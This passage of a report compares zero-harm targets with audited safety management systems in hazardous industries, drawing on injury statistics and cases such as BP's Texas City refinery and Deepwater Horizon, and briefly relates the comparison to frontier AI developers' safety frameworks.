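# Zero-harm targets and audited safety management systems: which better secures safety commitments, and what this means for AI developers

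## Two ways for an organisation to commit itself to safety

Organisations whose work can kill or injure people, such as oil refineries, airlines, railways and building contractors, usually commit publicly to safety, most often in one of two ways. A company may adopt a zero-harm target (also called a zero-accident or zero-incident goal), which is a publicly declared goal of no injuries, deaths or incidents. Or it may run a safety management system, which is a documented, repeated process for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and correcting faults, and open that system to a third-party audit. The auditor is independent of both the organisation and its customers, and examines the system against stated criteria. Many companies do both. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also face the question of which approach better secures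 a commitment to safety.

The chemical industry offers an example of each. Arch Chemicals, a Connecticut-based maker of biocides, used to set a maximum number of injuries for each year. Johnson reports in *Target zero* that customers began to ask why the company tolerated hurting its employees at all, and in 1998 it replaced the maximum with a programme named "Goal is Zero". The goal covered injuries to employees and contractors, as well as incidents in manufacturing and distribution. Such a goal specifies the result but not how the company will achieve it.

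A rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1996 requires plants that hold large stocks of toxic or flammable chemicals to analyse their hazards, set up a plan to prevent accidental releases and prepare for emergencies. According to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), inspectors may arrive unannounced to check whether a plant's plan meets the rule and whether the plant has followed it, and the agency has also experimented with private third-party auditors, including engineers who work for insurers. Because these checks assess the plan and how well the plant follows it, a plant could pass despite a small leak that year, or fail without one.

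### Hazards, injuries and major accidents

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine, an unguarded saw, or a driver at the end of a double shift. The risk lexicon of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards defines risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the probability that the hazard will cause harm. If the valves on a full chlorine tank corrode, the hazard stays the same, but the risk rises because a leak becomes more likely.

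*Investigating accidents and incidents*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines an accident as an event that results in injury or ill health. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a spanner falling from a scaffold and landing a metre from someone. The guide's term "incident" covers near misses and dangerous conditions that have not yet led to any event. Taken literally, a target of zero incidents is therefore far harder to meet than a target of zero accidents. In practice, the choice of phrase reveals little about how a company handles safety, so this report uses "zero-harm target" for all such targets.

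Companies and regulators compare everyday safety by means of the injury rate, the number of reported injuries per fixed number of workers or hours worked. The American version is:

injury rate = (injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 employees work in a year of 50 forty-hour weeks, according to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2016). The result is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. In an example from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a company with seven cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.5. If it counts only the three cases serious enough for the worker to take time off or move to other or lighter duties, the rate is 1.5. Readers therefore need to know which injuries a rate includes. OSHA also warns that a single injury changes the rate of a small workplace far more than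 that of a large one. One injury among ten full-time workers gives a rate of 10, and one among a thousand gives 0.1.

Injury rates mostly count ordinary harm such as falls, cuts and strains. Major accidents, such as refinery explosions and air crashes, are rare but cause many deaths or very large damage. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which afterwards examined the company's American refineries, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety deals with slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety deals with hazards that can release dangerous materials or energy, so its routine work covers leaks, excess pressure, corrosion, metal fatigue and alarms that fail to sound. Improving personal safety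 may not improve process safety. For example, a new handrail prevents falls but doesn't affect whether a relief valve will open.

People outside the process industries make the same distinction in different terms. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (2012), distinguishes "low-probability/high-consequence" accidents in aviation, shipping and rail from injuries at work.

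### A promised outcome and a demonstrated process

A company with a zero-harm target has promised an outcome. A company with an audited safety management system demonstrates a process. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, worked out this distinction for legal rules in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of their study of high-hazard industries. A regulator can command a firm to use some means or to reach (or avoid) some end. The command can also deal with a single contributor to the problem or with the problem as a whole. Crossing the two gives four types of rule, and the examples here come from the chapter:

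| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor | Install a particular type of valve | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels |
| The whole problem | Establish and execute a safety management program | Avoid a transportation accident |

The National Academies were writing about binding commands and expressly excluded voluntary goals, but the scheme also fits an organisation's voluntary promises. A zero-harm target belongs in the bottom right-hand cell and a safety management system in the bottom left. Both address the whole problem and let the organisation choose specific measures, such as which valve to use. Coglianese and Lazer reach a similar conclusion by dividing an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output. A management system applies to planning and a target to output, so neither prescribes how the organisation acts. The argument for leaving those actions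 to the organisation is that it usually knows more than any outsider about its own risks and how to control them.

The two kinds of promise differ in what counts as breaking them. An organisation can carry out its hazard analysis every year regardless of luck, so it is responsible if it breaks a promise about process. But no organisation fully controls outcomes. It may follow every procedure and still have a death on site, or neglect the procedures for years and hurt nobody. It is therefore unclear what a promise of zero harm commits an organisation to. DuPont, the American chemical company, changed its slogan from "Goal of Zero" to "Committed to Zero". Safety+Health's *'Committed to Zero'* explains that a goal is something one strives toward, whereas a commitment is more binding. DuPont still cannot control chance, so it can commit only its effort and money, which an outsider who sees only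 the injury count has to infer.

Process commitments have the opposite gap. Certification is a third party's written statement that a management system meets a standard, not that the firm has achieved any level of safety. The same limit applies where the law requires firms to have such a system. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the National Academies study, point out in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) that management rules do not oblige a firm to show any reduction in the risk of a major incident. Someone who lives next to a certified plant knows that an auditor found its system met a standard, but not how likely the plant is to explode.

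An organisation can use one device to support the other. DuPont (2019) said it was committed to zero injuries, illnesses and incidents, and in the same statement cited continual improvement of its operations and its adherence to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety management programme. A comparison therefore also has to cover what each device adds to the other.

### Where the two devices came from

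Zero goals arose in several places within a few decades. American defence contractors ran "Zero Defects" campaigns in the 1960s to eliminate human error in missile production. Japan began a national zero-accident campaign in 1973, borrowing partly from quality control, and the American construction industry launched a zero-injury target twenty years later. The best-known case in road safety is Sweden's Vision Zero, which parliament adopted in 1997 with the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic.

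Safety management systems owe more to disasters. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. This led OSHA to issue a rule on "process safety management" in 1992, as Coglianese and Lazer recount. Firms that use listed chemicals above a set quantity must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. In Europe the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, and a fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 men the following year. Regulators of shipping and offshore oil then moved in a similar direction. Australia's aviation, marine and rail industries have since added safety management systems to their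 regulations, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the harms that most worry people about these models, such as help with making a biological weapon, would be rare and very severe. In response, several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Such a company can be asked to promise a result or to follow a process that outsiders can audit. The same choice arose earlier for refineries and shipping lines.

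### Four tests of a safety commitment

Securing a commitment means making it likely that the organisation will keep it, and giving the people who depend on it some reason beyond the organisation's word to believe so. A lender does this by taking a mortgage, which gives the borrower something to lose and lets the lender worry less about the borrower's character. Safety commitments have no such obvious collateral, and four tests help to judge how far a target or an audited system makes up for that.

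One question is whether the device changes what people do on site and what managers spend money on. The case for a zero-harm target is that with any other target, as Dan Bennewitz of Arch Chemicals told Johnson, "you are willing to accept some level" of harm. The case for a management system is that it makes managers search for hazards they would otherwise have ignored. Either can be adopted on paper and then ignored. A company that was already careful may also adopt either one without changing anything it does, so a good safety record at a company with a target or a certificate does not show that the lower harm resulted from it.

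Another test is whether outsiders, such as regulators, customers, insurers and people who live nearby, can tell if the organisation is keeping its promise. Outcomes are harder to check than they look, because although they only need counting, the organisation itself usually does the counting. A process is harder to see from outside. Somebody has to go in, read the records, talk to the operators and compare what they do with what the documents prescribe, and everyone else then relies on that person's skill and independence. People also disagree about what "good management" consists of, as Coglianese and Lazer stress, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same plant.

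A safety commitment matters most under commercial pressure, when the plant is behind schedule or a competitor is about to get ahead, because safety costs money now and its benefit is preventing events that might never have happened. Managers may keep a public promise because breaking it would embarrass them, and may maintain an audited system because failing the audit would lose the firm a licence or a large customer. A determined management can still get around either commitment by redefining the target or looking for a more lenient auditor. How well a commitment holds depends largely on whether the organisation is free to withdraw. The National Academies use "regulation" to mean a binding command, with a government body to monitor compliance and impose consequences, whereas a company can revise a voluntary pledge whenever it likes.

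The last test is whether the device reduces rare severe accidents as well as common minor ones. A firm whose minor injuries fall from thirty a year to fifteen can be fairly confident that something has improved, provided that people are still reporting them. Major accidents are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose that one refinery has a 1 in 50 chance of a major accident each year and another has a 1 in 500 chance. The safer refinery will get through ten years without one about 98 per cent of the time (0.998^10), and the more dangerous refinery about 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10). Both will probably go a decade without a major accident, so such a record is very weak evidence of which refinery is safer.

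The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that a plant can go years without a process accident and still have serious problems, and that a clean record can make people complacent. This is a problem for a target of zero major accidents, since a badly run plant will meet it in most years. An auditor can at least inspect the relief valves this year. But explosions are so rare that it is also hard to tell whether audited plants have fewer of them than others.

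## How a zero-harm target works and what its count leaves out

A zero-harm target usually starts as a sentence in a speech or an annual report. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel noted that BP had an aspirational goal of "no accidents, no harm to people". A refinery manager can do little with that sentence, so the company picks a number to represent it. Companies tend to use the injury rate or the number of days since the last injury rather than deaths, because most sites have no deaths in most years and managers can't base decisions on a figure that rarely changes.

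The company may then tie its managers' bonuses to the injury rate, or give a whole crew a prize for a month in which nobody loses a day's work to injury. Clients may ask building contractors for their injury rates before letting them bid. This gives managers, crews and contractors reasons other than safety to want a low rate. A foreman can lower it by fixing a loose scaffold board. If the rate counts only injuries that keep someone off work, he can also lower it by finding a desk job the next morning for a man with a sprained wrist, and head office can't tell from the rate which he did.

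### The case for aiming at zero

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades studying how goals affect performance. In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), they reported that people with a specific, difficult goal generally do better than people who try to do their best. A goal directs attention to whatever serves it, raises effort, keeps people at the task for longer and prompts them to look for better methods. On a building site, that might mean a manager who walks the scaffolds more often and buys the guard rails he had been putting off. An instruction to "be as safe as you can" is weaker because nobody can tell when they have fallen short.

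Locke and Latham added the conditions that people must accept the goal, be able to reach it, and get feedback on their progress. A zero target does not fit these conditions well. Suppose the managers of a site with 200 workers halve its expected injuries from six a year to three. They have done very well, but if injuries happen independently of one another, the chance of a year with none has risen only from about 0.2 per cent (e^−6) to about 5 per cent (e^−3). Someone who looks only at whether the site reached zero will almost certainly see failure both before and after the improvement. The injury count is useful feedback, but whether the site reached zero is not, at least until the site is already very safe. An injury in January also means the site has missed the target for the year, whatever it does afterwards.

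Advocates reply that this treats zero as a quota when they mean it as a value. The Arch Chemicals manager made this argument when he or she objected that any other number means accepting some harm. Gerard Zwetsloot and colleagues, who proposed a research programme on the "zero accident vision" in 2013, also treat it as a long-term commitment to prevention and learning, separate from any target for next year's figures. Construction Industry RT, the Finnish construction employers' federation, tells its members both that zero accidents are possible and that they must investigate all accidents and dangerous situations.

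A company that means zero in this sense should welcome near-miss reports, since each one is a chance to prevent an injury. It should also be uneasy about tying anyone's pay to the injury count. BP declared zero harm as a value but also based bonuses on the count. A worker who has to guess which of the two management really cares about will probably decide it is the count, because the bonus depends on it.

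### The case against

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, has argued that zero-harm targets suppress the bad news a company most needs to hear. Managers have more control over how their staff classify an injury than over whether an accident happens. An injured worker is blamed for spoiling the record. Managers also spend their time on frequent minor injuries, such as cut fingers, at the expense of hazards that could kill a whole crew.

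Wider research on goals gives some support to this. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues, argues that specific, difficult goals narrow people's attention, encourage risk-taking and tempt them to cheat. In one of its cases, the American retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales goal of 147 dollars an hour in the early 1990s. Staff met it by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people made words out of scrambled letters and marked their own work. Those with a specific goal overstated their results more often than those simply trying to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal.

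Locke and Latham replied that *Goals Gone Wild* relied heavily on anecdotes, and that badly chosen goals and weak controls explained the failures. Their objection is convincing for the Sears case, since many companies set sales goals without systematic fraud. It is less convincing for the experiment, which resembled a site with a zero target, where the people who want to reach a number also do the counting. Neither side tested zero-harm targets specifically, but both accept that people with a goal direct their effort towards whatever the company measures, so it matters a great deal what the measure includes.

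### Reported incidents and true incidents

A company sees only the incidents that somebody reports:

reported incidents = true incidents × share reported

Suppose a site with 200 full-time workers has 20 injuries a year, and workers report 80 per cent of them, so the company records 16. It then declares a zero-harm target and ties the site bonus to it. The next year the site again has 20 injuries, but workers report only 40 per cent of them, so the company records 8. The recorded injury rate has fallen from 8 to 4 per 100 workers, and the company can state in its annual report that injuries have halved, even though just as many occurred and it now knows about fewer of the causes.

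The count can also rise when a site becomes safer and better informed about its injuries. A second site cuts its true injuries from 20 to 15, and the share reported rises from 40 to 80 per cent because its managers have stopped blaming people. Its recorded injuries rise from 8 to 12, so the site looks 50 per cent worse. Poor reporting can also make a small site appear to meet the target. If three people get hurt and each has a 40 per cent chance of reporting it, the site will record zero injuries about one time in five (0.6³).

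An injury can go uncounted because the worker doesn't report it, the supervisor decides not to record it, or a clinic treats it in a way that means it need not be recorded. American employers need not record an injury that requires only first aid, which includes closing a cut with adhesive strips but not with stitches. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would not need recording. Workers feared discipline or losing a prize, and employers feared higher insurance costs or losing bids for new work.

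Surveys of this kind show that the pressure exists, but not how many injuries go unrecorded. Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti (2008) estimated this by comparing the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same workforce. Contractors whose employees described a poor safety climate had left about 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with about 47 per cent where employees described a good climate. The companies differed in other ways, so the study cannot prove that the climate caused the gap. But if two of these contractors had logged the same number of injuries, the one with the worse climate probably had far more injuries.

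In Britain, employers must report serious injuries to the Health and Safety Executive, as well as lesser ones that keep someone off work for more than a set number of days. *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, an opinion article by the safety consultant Dominic Cooper, reviews three decades of these reports. According to Cooper, 25 per cent of the cases that companies reported as lesser injuries should have been reported as serious. The count also depends on the reporting threshold. In 2012 the regulator raised it from three days off work to seven, and the number of lesser injuries reported fell by 29,000 over the next 12 months.

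This evidence is stronger on the effects of pressure than on those of zero-harm targets. People almost certainly report less when reporting loses them money or causes them trouble. It is much less clear whether declaring a target of zero has the same effect when no pay, contract or blame depends on it, and the contractors in the study by Probst and colleagues did not differ in whether they had a zero-harm target.

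### Ten years without a major accident

Major accidents are much harder to hide than minor injuries such as a sprained wrist. No refinery could leave an explosion out of its log, so the reported count of major accidents is close to the true count, but the true count is nearly always zero.

Suppose a site has the same chance *p* of a major accident each year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of ten clean years is then (1 − *p*)^10. To find which values of *p* a clean decade rules out at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

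*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A site with a yearly explosion risk above 26 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the decade without one, so an outsider can reasonably rule out a risk that high. But 26 per cent a year means about one explosion every four years, which nobody would have expected of a working refinery anyway. Ruling out a yearly risk of 2 per cent by the same standard would take 149 years without an explosion.

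Such a record is weak evidence of safety. The two refineries in the previous section have yearly risks of 1 in 50 and 1 in 500. Someone who lives beside one of them, but doesn't know which, might start at even odds that hers is the safer one. After ten clean years, those odds rise to only 1.2 to 1, or about 55 per cent. Pooling sites gives somewhat stronger evidence. A company with five refineries and no major accident in ten years has 50 clean site-years, which rule out yearly risks above about 6 per cent per site, provided that all five are equally safe.

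Airlines keep far better records than most industries, and the same problem arises there. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alexander Wang weighted each fatal flight by the share of its passengers who died. A crash that killed every passenger counted as 1, and a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. Between 1987 and 1996, USAir flew about a fifth of the large US carriers' flights but accounted for 3.53 of their 6.63 weighted crashes. American Airlines had none in 7.2 million flights.

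USAir's poor record may have been bad luck. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11 per cent chance that the unluckiest would do as badly as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been roughly a fifth of the other airlines'. In the three years after 1996, USAir had no passenger deaths, and American had a fatal accident. Barnett and Wang also noted that an airline that averages one fatal accident a decade has a 37 per cent chance of a decade with none.

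World figures vary from year to year in the same way. *Aviation Safety* (Barnett, 2020) reports that more than four billion passengers flew on scheduled services in 2017 and that air accidents killed eight of them. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020), an account of Barnett's research, gives a slightly different figure of 12 deaths for 2017, and 473 for 2018. A claim in December 2017 that aviation had practically reached zero would have looked wrong within a year. Barnett advises looking at trends a decade at a time, which works for a whole industry with tens of millions of flights, but a single plant has too few events even for that.

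### Whether everyday injuries predict major accidents

Major accidents are too rare for their count to be a useful measure, so managers have long hoped to use common injuries as a proxy. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man who proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. He also held that small and large events have the same causes. If so, a company that prevents cut fingers also reduces its chance of an explosion. The ratio alone does not show that the causes are the same, since stumbles could outnumber explosions even if their causes differed.

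"Linking OII and RMP*Info Data" (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea directly on American chemical facilities, using two sets of records from 1996 to 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency had accident reports from 15,219 facilities with large stocks of toxic or flammable chemicals. OSHA had survey data on ordinary injuries and illnesses at about 80,000 workplaces a year. The study matched the records by name and address and found 1,086 facilities in both sets. These averaged 3.42 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers.

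The table compares the everyday injury rates of two groups of facilities with those of the other facilities. The first group is the 95 facilities that had a chemical accident in which somebody was hurt. The second is the 53 that had an accident involving a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage, or at least $100,000 in property damage.

| Kind of chemical accident, 1996–2000 | Everyday injury rate where it happened | Everyday injury rate where it did not |
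|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Death, evacuation, sheltering, environmental or major property damage | 2.62 | 3.46 |

Facilities that had major accidents had slightly lower injury rates than the others in the first comparison, and 24 per cent lower rates in the second. If good everyday safety protected a plant against major accidents, their rates should have been higher. Elliott and colleagues did not conclude that injuries make a plant safer, because the two kinds of risk occur mainly in different industries. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few everyday injuries but large amounts of explosive material.

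To allow for this, the researchers gave each facility a hazard score. For each listed chemical they divided the largest quantity on site by the quantity at which the law requires a report, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results. A plant that holds one chemical at four times the threshold scores 2, and each further doubling adds 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of an accident, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

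log(odds of an accident) = a smooth curve in the injury rate + an adjustment for the hazard score

The model allowed for a curved relationship, so it could detect a link that appears only at very high injury rates. Comparing plants with similar hazards removed the negative association but revealed no clear positive one. For accidents with injuries, the *p*-value was 0.14, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in seven. For the more varied group of deaths, evacuations and damage, it was 0.091, with no consistent trend. Facilities with more than 10 everyday injuries per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone. The same hint appeared in separate analyses of 335 food processors (*p* = 0.13) and 228 chemical manufacturers (*p* = 0.46), but it was not statistically significant in either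 group.

Elliott and colleagues distinguished two versions of the common belief about injury rates and major accidents. They found no support for the stronger version, that a low injury rate is enough to indicate a low risk of major accidents. They found limited support for the weaker version, that a plant needs a low injury rate to have a low major-accident risk but may need other things too. So a low injury rate doesn't show that the risk of a major accident is low, though a very high rate may be a warning.

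A null result from 53 or 95 accident sites cannot rule out a link between injury rates and chemical accidents. Only about three of the 1,086 facilities had a chemical accident that killed anyone, so most of the "major" accidents in the study were far smaller than Texas City. Under-reporting could also hide a real link. If the most careless plants also discourage workers from reporting injuries, they will have low recorded rates and more explosions, and the regression will show no link. A link to the true injury rate would be little help to a company that relies on its recorded rate, because its managers don't know the true one.

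Barnett and Wang found something similar in aviation when they correlated the rate of non-fatal events with the risk of death per flight for the largest American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. Every correlation was negative, from −0.10 for minor incidents to −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents, so passengers on airlines with more mishaps had, if anything, a lower risk of death. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled among the major carriers while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. The correlations are weak evidence of a negative link. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, and Barnett and Wang's work on USAir shows how much luck affects the death figures. But there is no sign in the data of the positive link on which Heinrich's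 idea depends.

*Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) compared fatal and non-fatal accidents at work in Finland between 1977 and 1991. The two moved in opposite directions, and in construction the relationship was statistically significant. The fatality rate among construction workers also rose when there was less building. Saloniemi and Oksanen took this as support for the view that the two types of accident have different causes, but warned that the non-fatal figures depend partly on how people come to record an accident. Fifteen years of national data are weak evidence about companies, because a recession changes who is working and on what. A single firm could still reduce both kinds of accident together.

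The longer British record that Cooper reviewed supports the same conclusion. Lesser injuries fell by about 66 per cent after 1989/90, while serious injuries and deaths together stayed at around 24,000 a year. These are counts, not rates, and the regulator changed the reporting rules twice during that period. Most of the 24,000 are injuries such as fractures, and few are deaths, so the figures provide little evidence about explosions or other major accidents. They are still evidence against Heinrich's belief that minor and serious injuries fall together.

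### Texas City, Longford and Deepwater Horizon

The best-documented case of managers mistaking a falling injury rate for general safety is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in March 2005. In July 2004 the site's managers told the visiting head of BP's refining business that they had a "best ever" recordable injury rate. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the managers had no plan to deal with deteriorating process safety. Three workers died at the site in 2004, but BP still raised the site's bonuses, which depended largely on financial results and personal safety.

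Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and other escapes of material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked these leaks, but nobody used the figures to manage the plant. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process accidents so far that year. He noted that such accidents were easy to ignore because, though costly, they were infrequent.

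Late in 2004 the refinery hired consultants, the Telos Group, who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants' explanation was that an injury counted against a manager while he was in the job, whereas the results of neglected equipment might appear later, "on someone else's watch". The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. It also listed as a risk that people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", so the injury rate that impressed BP's executives may have been too low.

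On 17 March 2005 the head of BP's Texas City refinery told his supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The explosion came six days later. According to the CSB, BP's executives had considered stepping in but held back because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, often called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, also found that BP had mistaken improved personal safety for evidence of acceptable process safety at all five of its American refineries.

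The regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where they were high, as a CSB investigator explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. A refinery with few recorded injuries could therefore escape the attention of the regulator as well as its own head office. OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite a series of fatal accidents there.

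Something similar may have happened at Longford in Australia, where an explosion and fire at an Esso gas plant killed two workers in 1998. The plant had an otherwise excellent safety record. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studied the accident, argued that firms attend to what they measure, and that focusing on injuries that keep people off work can make them complacent about major hazards. In April 2010, senior managers from BP and Transocean visited Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and congratulated the crew on seven years without such an injury. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety, citing its injury figures, and paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

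Investigators chose these three cases because each involved a disaster, and they don't write reports on the many plants with excellent injury rates that have never exploded. The cases therefore cannot show that a low injury rate raises the risk of disaster, but they do establish that it gives little protection. At Texas City, the documents show that executives relied on the injury rate when they decided not to act.

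### One safety culture or two

Many practitioners still believe that everyday safety and major-accident safety come from the same source. They argue that a company that repairs handrails promptly probably also repairs relief valves promptly, because both depend on managers who notice faults, spend money on them and listen to the people who find them. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a belief in a common culture of prudent risk management, and they tested it. Construction Industry RT offers supporting evidence from construction, where serious accidents are among those that have fallen the most, along with falls and injuries to fingers and eyes.

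Some evidence supports this belief for everyday injuries. Elliott and colleagues cite work by Brooks Carder and Patrick Ragan, who surveyed staff at 12 facilities about matters such as management commitment and training. The survey scores correlated closely with the facilities' injury rates. Nobody has been able to do the same for major accidents, because 12 facilities might not have one in a century.

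Texas City partly supports the common-culture view. The Telos consultants thought that working among badly maintained equipment had taught people to tolerate risk in their own behaviour. If they were right, the refinery had a single, poor culture. The injury rate still didn't reveal it, perhaps because frightened people reported fewer injuries, and perhaps because managers had worked hard to prevent the injuries that counted towards their bonuses. So even believers in a common culture have reason to distrust the injury rate as a measure of it.

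The obvious remedy is to reward managers for process safety as well. Texas City's bonus formula briefly included the share of process safety tasks, such as repairs after an inspection, that staff completed on time. BP removed that measure in 2003, and the share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. One site over two years is weak evidence, but it fits what Locke and Latham would predict about goals, and it suggests that managers neglected the tasks partly because their bonuses no longer depended on them. However, staff can tick a task off without doing it properly, even when a bonus depends on it. The Telos consultants had already warned of a "check the box" mentality at the refinery.

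## Results of zero goals and numerical targets at work and on the roads

Very few researchers have compared companies that declare a zero-harm target with companies that do not. In the best-known comparison, *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) examined four years of accident data from the Health and Safety Executive and how large British contractors described their approach to safety. They found that people on projects with a zero policy seemed slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury, and called this a possible "zero paradox".

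Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a hostile review by a firm of accident investigators, gives the figures from Sherratt and Dainty's study. The study covered 20 of the largest contractors by turnover from 2011–12 to 2014–15 and used their websites to decide which had committed to a zero goal.

| | 9 contractors with a zero policy | 11 contractors without |
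|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The ratio of the two rates is 7/6, or about 1.17. If each injury happened independently of the others, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm would be about √(1/218 + 1/135) ≈ 0.11. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from 0.94 to 1.45, so the data are consistent with anything from 6 per cent fewer serious accidents at the zero firms to 45 per cent more. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because rates of 6.51 and 6.49 would also appear as 7 and 6.

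The difference in deaths is more striking but is weaker evidence. Judging by the table, the zero firms had about 58 per cent of the combined turnover, so if all 20 firms were equally safe, all four deaths would occur at zero firms about one time in nine (0.58⁴). According to Neucom's analysis, three of the four occurred at one company, Laing O'Rourke. Deaths are too rare to support a comparison of 20 firms. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) counts 35 workers killed in the whole industry in 2024/25.

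Turnover is also a poor proxy for how much dangerous work a firm does. A contractor that fits out expensive offices may earn far more per hour of labour than one that digs foundations, and would look safer on this measure even if its sites were no better run. Reporting may also differ between the groups, since a firm that takes its zero policy seriously might report injuries that another firm would leave out. The regulator changed its reporting rules during the four years, but the change applied to both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

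### What a contractor's website reveals

The most serious objection is that a website shows what a company advertises, which may differ from what it does. Rawlinson, who reviewed large contractors' web pages promoting their safety work, warned that marketing might overtake practicality. Neucom cites a major contractor's safety director, who told a trade magazine that the firm's zero harm was "a form of window dressing for clients", while the firm concentrated on what it saw as the major risks. Sherratt and Dainty did not visit sites, so they couldn't distinguish such a firm from one that had reorganised its work around the goal.

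Neucom goes further, arguing that Laing O'Rourke should not have been counted in the zero group. The company's board had signed up to the Mission Zero programme, but three people died between November 2013 and October 2014. After the second death, a government inspector said the company had done nothing about a trend of workers doing tasks they weren't trained for. In the third case, concrete panels toppled onto a worker, and the judge blamed the lack of a safe place or system of work. Two subsidiaries paid fines of £1.3 million and £1.2 million. If Laing O'Rourke were moved to the other group, the zero group would have one death and the other group three.

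This correction is unfair to the study. Moving a company out of the zero group because people died there makes it nearly certain that zero companies will look safe. Sherratt and Dainty measured the effect of declaring a zero policy, so a company that declares one and then neglects training is a valid example of what can follow. A fair test of zero policies that companies actually carry out would require choosing the qualifying companies before looking at the accident figures. Nobody appears to have done this for British construction.

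Dekker, the safety researcher who opposes zero targets, praised Sherratt and Dainty for doing nearly everything possible to control for other influences, but the numbers do not support that praise. Sherratt and Dainty advised caution about their own findings, but also wrote that large organisations seemed right to be abandoning zero. A gap of 7 to 6 is too small to support that conclusion. The study does make it harder to believe that announcing a zero policy greatly reduces serious accidents. Even rough data should have shown a large fall, unless the zero firms also did much more dangerous work.

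Laing O'Rourke turned to Dekker's ideas. Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace ‘Safety Differently’?* describes his approach as hard to promote in construction, because companies must give up the goal of zero harm and accept that accidents are to some extent part of working life.

### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Advocates of zero goals usually point to Alcoa, the American aluminium producer. Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987, when its profits and safety were poor. He told managers to put safety first and set a goal of zero injuries across its 342 facilities in 43 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance*.

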